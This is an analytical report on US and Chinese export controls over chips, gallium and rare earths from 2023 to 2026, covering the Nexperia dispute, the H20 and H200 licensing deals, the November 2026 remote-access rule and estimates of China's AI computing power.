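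American users held 3,410 kg of gallium at the end of 2024 and had used 18,700 kg that year, which gives them about 67 days of stock. China had supplied 18% of American metal imports in 2021 to 2024, or some 2,000 kg a year, about 11% of consumption. By the stock formula, losing only that supply would leave

67 / 0.11 = about 610 days.

If the supply of gallium from recyclers also stopped, the stock would last little more than two months. That case became more plausible in 2025, when China's gallium exports to the whole world fell 94%, according to Hart and Funaiole's *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*. The price outside China reached a record $1,850 per kilogram in April 2026, more than three times its level at the start of 2025, while the price inside China held steady.

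At that price, a year's American consumption would cost roughly $27 million more than at the 2024 import price. That is very little for the industries involved, and the danger is that they will be unable to buy the metal at all. In *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions*, Nassar, Shojaeddini and colleagues (2024) modelled a complete halt to China's net exports of the two metals and estimated that US economic output would fall by $3.4 billion (range $1.7 billion to $9.0 billion). Gallium alone accounted for $3.1 billion of this. More than 40% of the loss would fall on makers of semiconductor devices, and gallium prices would rise by over 150%, according to Semiconductor Today.

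Prices rose more than the model predicted, but nobody has shown that output fell as the model implies. The central estimate of that fall is only about 0.01% of the US economy. The military effect could matter more. Hart and Funaiole cite an estimate that a THAAD missile-defence battery needs roughly 77 kg of gallium, and the Pentagon reportedly had no gallium reserve in 2023.

China suspended the ban in November 2025 as part of the trade truce. The White House said that China would issue general licences, which it called "the de facto removal" of controls imposed since 2023. China's notice suspended only the ban and did not mention the 2023 licences. In early 2026 AXT, a large maker of gallium arsenide wafers with plants in China, said it had received permits for customers in Asia and Europe but none for the United States.

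Hart and Funaiole suggest four possible reasons: a backlog of applications, concern about American weapons, a wish to favour Chinese chipmakers, or a wish to keep a bargaining tool. The backlog explanation becomes less convincing as the months pass. The other three could all be true at once, and officials can act on any of them by leaving applications undecided.

The metals controls led to no obvious concession on their own. The Dutch and Japanese equipment rules took effect in 2023 as planned, and Washington kept its December 2024 controls.

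### Rare earths

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. Several are essential for making strong magnets that keep working at high temperatures, which are used in car motors, missiles and the moving stages of lithography machines. Chipmakers also use yttrium, one of the 17, to protect the insides of etching machines.

China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, and for magnets containing them, on 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs. The rule named no target country, so European and Asian factories had to apply too. In a 2025 survey cited by SIPRI, importers said that officials were slow and sometimes wanted photographs of the importers' production lines.

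China exported 1,238 tonnes of rare earth magnets that May, 74% less than a year earlier. Ford closed its Chicago plant for a week that month, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift car in Japan on 26 May, 52 days after China began requiring licences. For an application filed on the first day, the deadline for a decision was about the second week of June. So MOFCOM could have caused both stoppages without refusing a licence or missing a deadline. Exports recovered to 6,146 tonnes in August, which shows that officials could restore supply quickly.

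Through the April licences, China won a July deal that ended the American licence requirement for chip design software. But the United States had imposed that requirement during the same dispute, and its older chip controls did not change.

The rules of 9 October 2025 went much further. Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026) lists six notices, which covered five more rare earths, processing equipment and technology, superhard materials and some battery products. One required a Chinese licence for certain foreign-made rare-earth items if controlled Chinese material made up 0.1% or more of their value. A German magnet worth $20 would need a licence if it contained two cents' worth of that material. The usual American threshold for goods going to China is 25%, which for the same magnet would be $5 of controlled American content.

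The rules also covered chipmaking. China would judge applications case by case if the rare earths were for logic chips at 14 nm or below, memory with 256 or more layers, the machines that make either, or AI with potential military uses. It would normally reject applications for foreign military users. The case-by-case categories closely resemble those in the American rule of October 2022. The Chinese rules would have given officials a say over supplies to TSMC, Samsung and ASML, and a reason to ask what each was making.

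China suspended the clause on foreign content before it was due to start on 1 December 2025, so it never stopped a shipment and any effect came from the threat. Ten days before China announced the October notices, BIS had extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Washington suspended this "affiliates rule" for a year when China suspended the notices. It also lowered tariffs, but *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) lists Chinese promises on soybeans and fentanyl ingredients in the same exchange. The affiliates rule is the clearest case of a Chinese supply threat winning relief from an American export control, although each side mainly paused its own newest measure.

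### In force in December 2026

| Chinese measure | Introduced | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium | August 2023 | In force |
| Ban in principle on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the US | December 2024 | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use items for US military users | December 2024 | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
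| Unreliable Entity List measures against 11 US organisations | April 2025 | Suspended for two months from 10 November 2026 |
| Six notices on rare earths, foreign-made goods, batteries and superhard materials | October 2025 | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |

China extended all the suspensions in November 2026, each by about two months. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters report, covers the October notices, and Wang (2026) covers the metals ban in *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items*. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that the ban on military users stays in place. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) adds that Chinese companies may apply to deal with the 11 American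 organisations. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) stresses that the April 2025 licences still apply to dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers need for high-performance magnets.

A licensing requirement does not necessarily cause a shortage. At the end of 2025, China began granting general licences, which allow repeated shipments, for rare earths, and some European companies received them. SIPRI cites reports that officials have been selective about who gets them.

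China has also opened disputes with Japan and the EU, which its truce with Washington does not cover. In January 2026 it banned exports of dual-use items to Japanese military users after the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, made remarks about Taiwan. It later put 20 Japanese organisations on its export control list, which bars them from receiving dual-use items, and 20 on a watch list. In April it put seven EU organisations on the control list over arms sales to Taiwan, the day after new EU sanctions on Russia that also hit Chinese suppliers. If the EU listings were meant to discourage further sanctions on Russia, they failed, because the EU adopted more that autumn. The success of the measures against Japan is harder to judge. SIPRI says observers have also read them as a warning to other countries about Taiwan.

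### Nexperia: wafers in Europe, packaging in China

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes diodes, transistors and other simple chips that mostly sell for a few cents. A car contains hundreds of them. Nexperia processes many of its wafers in Hamburg and Manchester, but before the dispute it sent about 70% of its European output to China, mainly to a plant in Dongguan, for cutting, packaging and testing. The Chinese electronics group Wingtech has owned the company since 2019.

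BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, and the affiliates rule of 29 September 2025 extended the restrictions to its Dutch subsidiary, Nexperia. The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law on the availability of goods to take power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions for up to a year, saying he feared its technology and production would leave Europe. Separately, the Enterprise Chamber, a court in Amsterdam, suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, over an alleged conflict of interest and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under outside management. Karremans denied acting for the United States, but court papers show that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Zhang would almost certainly have to be replaced for Nexperia to escape the restrictions.

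China responded on 4 October by forbidding Nexperia's Chinese operations and their subcontractors to export certain finished chips and parts. The European plants could still make wafers, but they had lost most of their packaging capacity, and Nexperia's packaging plants in Malaysia and the Philippines could not take over quickly. On 26 October, the Dutch headquarters stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying that the Chinese unit had not paid for them.

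Honda suffered the best-documented losses. It cut output in the United States and Canada from 27 October and stopped production at its plant in Celaya, Mexico, the next day. In November it estimated the loss at about 110,000 cars and 150 billion yen of operating profit, roughly $9,000 a car. Nissan cut production at its Kyushu plant by about 900 cars in one week of November, and the parts maker Bosch shortened working hours at some European plants. European carmakers mostly kept producing cars by using stockpiled and substitute parts.

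The Celaya plant stopped 24 days after the export block. Honda has not published its stock of Nexperia chips, but the formula S / f can be worked backwards. If the plant lost all its supply of some essential chip, it and its suppliers held about 24 days' worth, including chips already on their way. If it lost 70%, in line with Nexperia's dependence on China, they held

24 × 0.7 = about 17 days.

The true figure depends on which chip ran out first. Either way, the stock could not last until engineers had approved a substitute.

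China began exempting civilian exports in early November, after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, calling it a gesture of goodwill. China had thus won a concession from the Dutch government less than seven weeks after blocking exports. Wingtech did not get the company back, because the court's measures stayed in place. Qiao-Franco and colleagues think poor Dutch diplomacy before and after the intervention probably made the conflict worse. Better preparation might have included finding out how long carmakers could do without supplies from Dongguan.

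Finished chips could leave China again, but the two halves of Nexperia remained split. Honda halted production at plants in Japan and China for several days around the New Year, again because of a chip shortage. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered an investigation of Nexperia and kept Zhang suspended.

The dispute then moved further into the courts. Wingtech is demanding 8 billion yuan ($1.12 billion) from Nexperia and others for carrying out "discriminatory restrictive measures", according to China Daily's *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (2026). The phrase comes from China's 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which lets a Chinese company sue those who help apply foreign sanctions to it. Evertiq's *Chinese court freezes Nexperia assets worth €270 million* (2026) reports that a Chinese court froze shares worth about €274 million in five of Nexperia's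 Chinese subsidiaries. Nexperia has in turn sued Wingtech, Zhang and its own former Chinese unit in the Netherlands for $2 billion. It claims that they set up a competing supply chain in China, according to Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026).

On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims, with penalties of up to €300 million if it refuses. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no force in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) reports that the company's shares have fallen more than 70% in 2026. China's export block seemed intended to help Wingtech, but it did not protect the company.

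### Taiwan and South Africa

On 23 September 2025, Taiwan's trade authorities announced that 47 products, including chips, would need approval before export to South Africa, starting in 60 days. The announcement came after South Africa, which has no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan, downgraded the status of Taiwan's representative office in Pretoria and told Taiwan to move it out of the capital. Taiwan, a frequent target of Chinese pressure, blamed China for South Africa's actions.

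Two days later Taiwan put the measure on hold because South Africa had asked for talks. No shipment was stopped, so the episode doesn't show how badly a cutoff would have hurt South African industry. Talks were a small concession, and South Africa had not agreed to let the office stay where it was.

Taiwan had less power over South Africa than Taiwan's share of chipmaking suggests. South Africa buys few chips directly, and many of the chips it uses arrive inside finished electronics from other countries, which a Taiwanese export licence would not normally cover. South Africa could also have retaliated. It mines more platinum than any other country, and its foreign ministry pointed out that chipmakers depend on it for platinum-group metals.

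## 2025 to 2026: access to AI chips becomes a bargaining matter

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to set how many AI chips each country could buy. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to any country, but exempted many buyers based on their location. Most companies had until 15 May to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*.

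### Three groups of countries

| Group | Members | Access to the best chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | The United States and 18 others, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan | No cap for companies based there |
| Middle group | Most of the world, including India, Poland, Singapore and Saudi Arabia | National cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 |
| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | About two dozen, including China, Russia and Iran | Licence normally refused |

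TPP is the American measure of a chip's computing power, and an H100 has a TPP of 15,832. The cap for a country in the middle group therefore came to

790,000,000 / 15,832 = about 49,900 H100s.

A government could double its cap by signing an arrangement with Washington on security standards. Small orders did not count towards the cap, up to a limit that Faegre Drinker (2025) puts at 26.9 million TPP a year for each buyer, or about 1,700 H100s.

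Large cloud companies could avoid the national caps by getting approval in advance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* describes the approval programme as an update of an older one for data centres. An approved company from an allied country had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in allied countries and could put no more than 7% in any one country of the middle group. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. If it had a million chips, for example, it could place at most 70,000 in India and had to keep at least 500,000 at home.

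The rule left 17 of the EU's 27 members in the middle group, although they share a single market with Germany and France. Nvidia and other American companies argued that capped countries would turn to Chinese suppliers. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

The Trump administration then negotiated with buyers one at a time. During the president's visit to the Gulf that week, American and Emirati officials discussed letting the United Arab Emirates import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year. The Diffusion Rule would have allowed it a tenth of that number over three years without special approval. The Biden administration had also bargained with chips, but mainly for security commitments, while the Trump administration wanted investment and trade concessions as well.

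### The H20 ban and its reversal

Nvidia had designed the H20 chip to fall just below the 2023 US export limits. On 9 April 2025, the US government told the company by letter that it now needed a licence to sell the chip to China, because Chinese buyers might use it in a supercomputer. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for H20 stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. China had begun requiring licences to export seven rare earths five days before the letter.

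In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences after all. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the decision to the deal in which China resumed exports of rare earth magnets. He also defended it by saying that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that the United States wanted Chinese developers to depend on American technology. Neither explanation addressed the supercomputer risk that the government had cited in April, and the government published no new assessment of it.

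In August 2025 President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from the chips it licensed them to sell to China. He said he had first asked for 20%. Lawyers doubted that the arrangement was legal. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act bars the government from charging a fee to consider a licence application. Officials could reply that the companies had agreed to pay voluntarily, though a company that needs a licence to make any sale has little freedom to refuse. The government published no regulation setting out the arrangement.

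### China discourages purchases

Chinese officials were wary of the H20's return. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had a "backdoor" that would let someone track it or switch it off. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

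Chinese officials reportedly urged the country's companies that August to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September the regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China. Nvidia's H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October, so the US government's 15% share was worth very little.

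China had several reasons to refuse chips it had spent years demanding. Buying from Nvidia takes orders away from Huawei, and a Chinese company that builds its software around Nvidia's chips is vulnerable to another American ban. Refusing also improved China's bargaining position, because the United States could not ask for much in return for chips that China said it did not want. Chinese companies were more eager to buy than their government, because Nvidia's chips were better and easier to program.

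### January 2026: conditional sales of the H200

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25%. The H200 uses the same processor design as the H100, with more and faster memory. Its TPP is 15,832, more than three times the 2023 rule's limit of 4,800 and 6.7 times the H20's TPP.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the new policy into law on 15 January. Companies still need a licence, but officials now decide case by case on chips that meet two limits, instead of starting from a presumption of refusal:

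- a TPP below 21,000;
- a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

The H200 has a memory bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes per second, so it qualifies, as does AMD's MI325X. Nvidia's next-generation B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so it does not. The limit on memory bandwidth filled a gap in the 2023 rule, which had let Nvidia give the H20 fast memory.

The applicant must also satisfy these conditions:

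- **Supply:** the chip is already on sale in the United States, and exports to China will not delay American orders or take foundry capacity from them.
- **Volume:** the total computing power of a product exported to China and Macau is no more than 50% of what American customers have received of the same product.
- **Use:** the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons purposes, and no forbidden user will get remote access to them.
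- **Customers:** the buyer screens its own customers, and the exporter gives BIS a list of intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, or with headquarters there.
- **Testing:** an independent laboratory in the United States, with its headquarters there, checks a sample from every shipment.

The volume limit covers everything shipped since the product went on sale. If Nvidia has shipped a million H200s to American customers, it can send up to 500,000 to China. A chip designed only for China, as the H20 was, would have no American sales, so its limit would be zero. For companies using this route, BIS removed the reason to design chips just below a threshold for the Chinese market. But 500,000 H200s would have ten times the computing power that the Diffusion Rule allowed Poland over three years.

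The policy covers only exports from the United States. TSMC makes the processors in Taiwan, so the finished chips have to enter the United States for testing before they can go to China. On 14 January Trump imposed a 25% tariff on such chips, exempting those that stay in American data centres. The government could therefore collect its share as an import duty, which avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports. The BIS rule does not mention a payment.

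It also treats Chinese companies differently depending on where they want the chips. BIS decides case by case whether a company such as Alibaba can import H200s into China, but applies a presumption of denial if the company wants to put the same chips in its own data centre in Malaysia. This difference is hard to justify on security grounds, since American officials can inspect a site in Malaysia more easily than one in China.

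H200 sales to China now needed approval from both Washington and Beijing. In January 2026, Chinese customs officials were reportedly told not to let the chip in. Reuters later reported that Beijing had approved a first batch for a few large companies.

### The truce of autumn 2025

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and agreed to pause an escalation that had come to involve both countries' supply chains. Each government published its own account of the terms, and they did not release a joint signed text.

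| The United States suspended | China suspended |
|---|---|
| The affiliates rule, for one year from 10 November 2025 | The October 2025 notices on rare earths and other items |
| Port fees on Chinese ships, for a year | Its own port fees on American ships |
| Part of its tariffs on Chinese goods, for a year | Part of its retaliatory tariffs |
| | The ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States |

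Under the affiliates rule, BIS would have added up the stakes of all listed owners to see whether they reached half. If one listed company held 30% of a chip designer and another held 25%, the designer would have been restricted, even though neither controlled it alone. Without the rule, exporters need a licence only if the designer itself is on the list or some other control applies. A listed company can therefore form a new subsidiary, which can buy American goods until BIS identifies it and adds it to the list.

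The controls that the United States introduced between 2022 and 2024 on AI chips, high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment stayed in force, as did the rare earth licensing requirements that China introduced in April 2025.

In September 2026, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments had agreed to extend the truce to 10 January 2027. Scott Kennedy of CSIS told Ganglani that attention had shifted since 2025 from tariffs to export controls, and that the leaders might negotiate up to the deadline. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November but did not resolve the dispute over chip controls. They were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida.

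### November 2026: five countries and rented chips

A new American rule on AI chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had released it three days earlier as an interim final rule, which applies while the public comments on it. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. Treasury Secretary Bessent had also announced the extension of the truce, so his department was involved in both trade talks with China and drafting chip controls.

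The rule concerns remote access to chips in foreign data centres. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, explains that this was lawful for so long because BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, and confirmed that view in 2014.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has two separate licence requirements, which press accounts have tended to treat as one.

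One depends on the destination. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion (the movement of goods to forbidden users). Chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) leaves out this exemption, which is important because American companies own many of the largest data centres in the region.

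The other requirement depends on the customer, and it applies to foreign data centres in every country. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips are for a data centre that will give "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is more than 12 million TPP. In H100s, this is

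12,000,000 / 15,832 = 757.96,

so 757 chips stay below the threshold and 758 exceed it. Since the threshold measures computing power, it takes fewer of the newer chips to reach it. About 334 B200s are enough.

The table shows how the two requirements apply to new deliveries of H100s, assuming the data centre serves no other customers from embargoed countries.

| Data centre | H100s serving Chinese companies | Licence because of the country? | Licence because of the customers? |
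|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian-owned, in Malaysia | 500 | Yes | No |
| Malaysian-owned, in Malaysia | 800 | Yes | Yes |
| American-owned, in Malaysia | 800 | No, if the exporter reports | Yes |
| German-owned, in Germany | 800 | No | Yes |

BIS has not banned remote access, although the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) says the rule blocks Chinese AI companies from using it. Officials will review data-centre applications case by case. Under this provision, no licence is needed for access below the threshold or for recommendation systems like those that online shops and social media companies use. The rule regulates exports, re-exports and transfers in foreign countries, so it does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States.

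Operators cannot easily avoid the threshold by dividing their chips among several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS adds together "linked" data centres, which share resources and work as one. Building an American chip into a foreign server does not help either, because the usual exemption for products with little American content does not apply. But a Chinese company could perhaps rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. That would be enough for running models, but training one large model would be awkward because it needs fast connections between the chips.

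How restrictive the threshold is depends on what a company wants to do with 757 H100s. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million hours of H800 time. The H800 has the same arithmetic performance as the H100, so 757 chips could repeat that run in

2,788,000 / 757 = about 3,680 hours,

or five months, leaving aside the experiments that came before it. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations, the size at which the Diffusion Rule began to control AI models, would take the same chips more than ten years at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. The threshold therefore leaves room for serious work but not for training the largest models.

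### Data centres already serving Chinese customers

BIS also requires a licence if a data centre starts providing more than the threshold to companies from embargoed countries after receiving its chips, because a requirement limited to new shipments would not have covered chips already installed abroad. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

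This wording shows how BIS can influence an operator in Malaysia that it has no power to inspect. The operator already has its chips, but it will want newer ones, and BIS can refuse them. An operator that doesn't expect to buy more from the United States has less to fear. Morrison Foerster also calls some of the government's statements about earlier remote access "contestable", which is understandable given the advice BIS published in 2009 and 2014.

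BIS also warned foreign governments that if a country tolerates evasion, the United States may restrict imports from it, require more licences, lower its standing in the export control system or put its companies on the Entity List.

Since January 2025 BIS has presumed that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless the designer is on an approved list or the manufacturer can show otherwise. A less noticed part of the new rule gives foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to rebut that presumption for designers in countries that need a licence. This addresses the kind of deception Huawei used to get its Ascend chips from TSMC, but it will also mean more paperwork for honest designers in places such as Singapore.

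### Replies from China and Singapore

China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and long-arm jurisdiction, meaning the application of US law to conduct in other countries. According to Xinhua, the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the rule interfered with normal trade between China and other countries and went against what China and the United States had agreed. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but also asked it to return to consultation.

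The complaint about a broken understanding is hard to assess without an agreed text. The published terms of the truce did not forbid new chip controls. China can reasonably argue that a truce means little if one side may impose new restrictions, while Washington can argue that it promised only to suspend particular measures. A treaty would normally define what the parties had promised to stop doing and provide a procedure for settling such disputes.

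Singapore's government was reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). Singapore had joined the controls on Russia and signed the Pax Silica Declaration, and Malaysia had agreed to cooperate on controlling sensitive technology. The American list still included both countries, which gives other governments a reason to ask for firmer assurances before making similar commitments.

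### AI models and Congress

The November rule also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, which had remained in the regulations for 18 months after BIS dropped its plans to enforce it. The repeal removed the first general American control on AI models. That control applied to the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published the weights. Weights are the numbers that are set during training and needed to run a model. Officials had reasoned that keeping chips from a country would achieve little if someone there could copy a finished model.

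Export policy still covers AI models in some ways. Under the H200 rule, a cloud provider or its customer may not pass the weights of a model trained on the chips to a user the exporter has not disclosed, unless BIS agrees. A government letter has separately extended licensing to AI models. BIS can use such letters to impose a licence requirement on particular companies without publishing a rule, as it did for the H20. Letters are quick, but competitors and foreign governments may not learn their terms.

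Members of Congress from both parties have tried to take some of these decisions away from the president. Their main bills on AI chips would work in different ways:

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location, and sellers to report signs of diversion |
| GAIN AI Act | Make sellers offer scarce chips to American buyers before selling to countries of concern |
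| Remote Access Security Act | Give BIS express power to control remote access |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Give Congress 30 days to block a chip sale to a country of concern, as it can with arms sales |

The Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the annual defence bill in 2025, but negotiators dropped it from the final text. The H200 rule later did something similar by requiring exporters to certify that sales to China would not delay American orders. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 to 22. The bill would give controls on remote access a firmer legal basis, since the November rule regulates the chips and not the service. In December 2026 the House included two bills on AI chips and the MATCH Act on equipment in its final version of the defence bill.

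If Congress wrote the limits into law, a president would have less to offer China, which supporters consider the purpose of legislating. A law would also make American policy more predictable for allies and companies, but mistakes would take longer to correct, and chips change every year or two.

### Whether a control can be traded and still protect

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule by saying that the most advanced American AI chips were "simply not for sale" to China. His statement arguably excludes the H200, which is no longer the most advanced chip and had by then been for sale to China, with conditions, for ten months. But until January the H200 had faced a presumption of refusal, on the grounds that chips of its power could help China develop weapons.

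Critics of the trades argue that a payment does not reduce that danger, because an H20 is just as useful to a Chinese weapons laboratory after Nvidia has given the US Treasury 15% of the price. They say the government should not have accepted money or magnets for ignoring the danger if it was real in April 2025, and that the ban had no security purpose otherwise. Washington has also asked the Netherlands and Japan to give up sales of chipmaking machines to China for the sake of common security, and the critics worry that this request is harder to make while the United States takes a percentage of Nvidia's sales there.

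The administration's defenders argue that a trade deal can also serve security. Rare earth magnets go into American missiles and aircraft, so restoring their supply may protect the country better than withholding a second-rate chip. They add that sales keep Chinese developers using Nvidia's software and deprive Huawei of customers, and that China has no reason to offer anything in return for a control the government can never relax. CoCom's members relaxed their controls on China in the 1980s for political reasons, and few people concluded from this that the remaining controls on the Soviet Union were a sham.

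Much of this disagreement is about whether the government examined the risk before it made the trade. The critics have the better case on the H20. The government banned the chip over a specific danger and allowed it three months later, after a dispute about magnets, without explaining whether the danger had changed. The suspension of the affiliates rule has the same weakness, since China's pause of its rare earth notices did not make listed companies any less likely to buy through subsidiaries.

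The H200 rule is more defensible because some of its conditions reduce the risk. It limits how much computing power China gets, and the laboratory test makes it hard to ship a better chip than the licence allows. The conditions on military use are weaker because BIS relies largely on what Chinese buyers tell the exporter about themselves and their customers. BIS had earlier justified countrywide controls by saying it could not trust such claims.

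The argument that sales preserve dependence on American technology also holds only if China lets its companies become dependent, and in 2025 Chinese officials worked to prevent that. They could accept some H200s to meet an immediate shortage while still directing most orders to Huawei.

The November rule suggests that not everything was negotiable. Washington tightened its controls three days before a summit, during a truce, at the risk of losing access to rare earths. But the administration could still soften the rule or delay it as part of an extension of the truce, because the truce expires on 10 January, nine days before the public comment period ends and more than a month before existing data centres need their licences.

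Bargaining may also weaken the legal defense of the controls. At the World Trade Organization, the United States defends them as a matter of essential security, and the panel in the Russian case expected governments to make that claim in good faith. China could cite the 15% arrangement as a sign that the motive was commercial. The United States could answer that governments often relax security measures when circumstances change, but its answer would be stronger if it could show what had changed.

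## By late 2026: what the controls did to AI chip supply

China's government publishes no count of the country's AI chips, so most figures for the effect of the American controls are estimates. Company accounts and customs records show a few effects directly, such as Nvidia's lost sales. Researchers estimate the rest from satellite pictures, court papers and supplies of parts. Their forecasts for 2028 also depend on assumptions about how fast Chinese factories will grow. They usually give results in H100-equivalents, calculated by dividing a chip's peak arithmetic speed by that of Nvidia's H100.

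### China's stock of computing power

By the end of 2025, China had legally imported or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. This figure follows from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which counts almost 300,000 H100-equivalents in known smuggling allegations, about a quarter of the legal total. Its median estimate for all smuggling, including undetected cases, is 660,000. Adding that to the legal total gives just under 1.9 million, or 8% to 9% of the world's AI computing power.

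Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reaches a similar share from customs records and production data. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. Both estimates come from the same research group, so their agreement is only modest evidence that the share is right.

The gap between China and the United States is wider for their largest single sites than for their national totals. Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that it has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

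In Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), analysts count a building as operating once satellite images show that it is complete and its cooling-tower fans are turning. They infer its electricity use from the cooling equipment, and the number of chips from power, company statements and the chips Huawei had available. By August 2026, three buildings were running, with 170 megawatts for computing equipment and about 81,000 H100-equivalents.

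Satellite images show the buildings but not the chips inside, so Epoch AI assumes that about 76% of the racks are in use, the reported rate for the area. If 60% were in use, Horinger would have about 64,000 H100-equivalents, or 5.5% of Colossus 2's capacity. Even with every rack in use, it would have only 9%. The comparison matters most for training the largest models, because China can run finished models at many smaller sites.

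### Huawei's chips

Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI also compares it with Nvidia's current B300, which performs 13.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, 6.75 times the Ascend's two quadrillion. Huawei is much closer in memory speed. The 950DT, the version with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), moves 4 terabytes per second, half as much as the B300.

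The two gaps differ because memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the memory size and bandwidth of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled roughly every 3.3 to 3.4 years, compared with 1.43 years for 16-bit arithmetic. At those rates, a company four years behind trails by

2^(4 / 1.43) = about 7 times in arithmetic,

2^(4 / 3.35) = about 2.3 times in memory bandwidth.

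Both results are close to the actual gaps between the Ascend 950DT and the B300. Huawei's chips are therefore more competitive at generating answers, which depends heavily on memory speed, than at training models.

Huawei also makes fewer chips than Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million. Huawei's total is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the upper end of the uncertainty range. Broadcom, another American company, supplies Google's AI chips, called TPUs. Epoch AI puts those shipments at 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

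Much of Huawei's production still relies on foreign memory:

| Chip | Estimated units, 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
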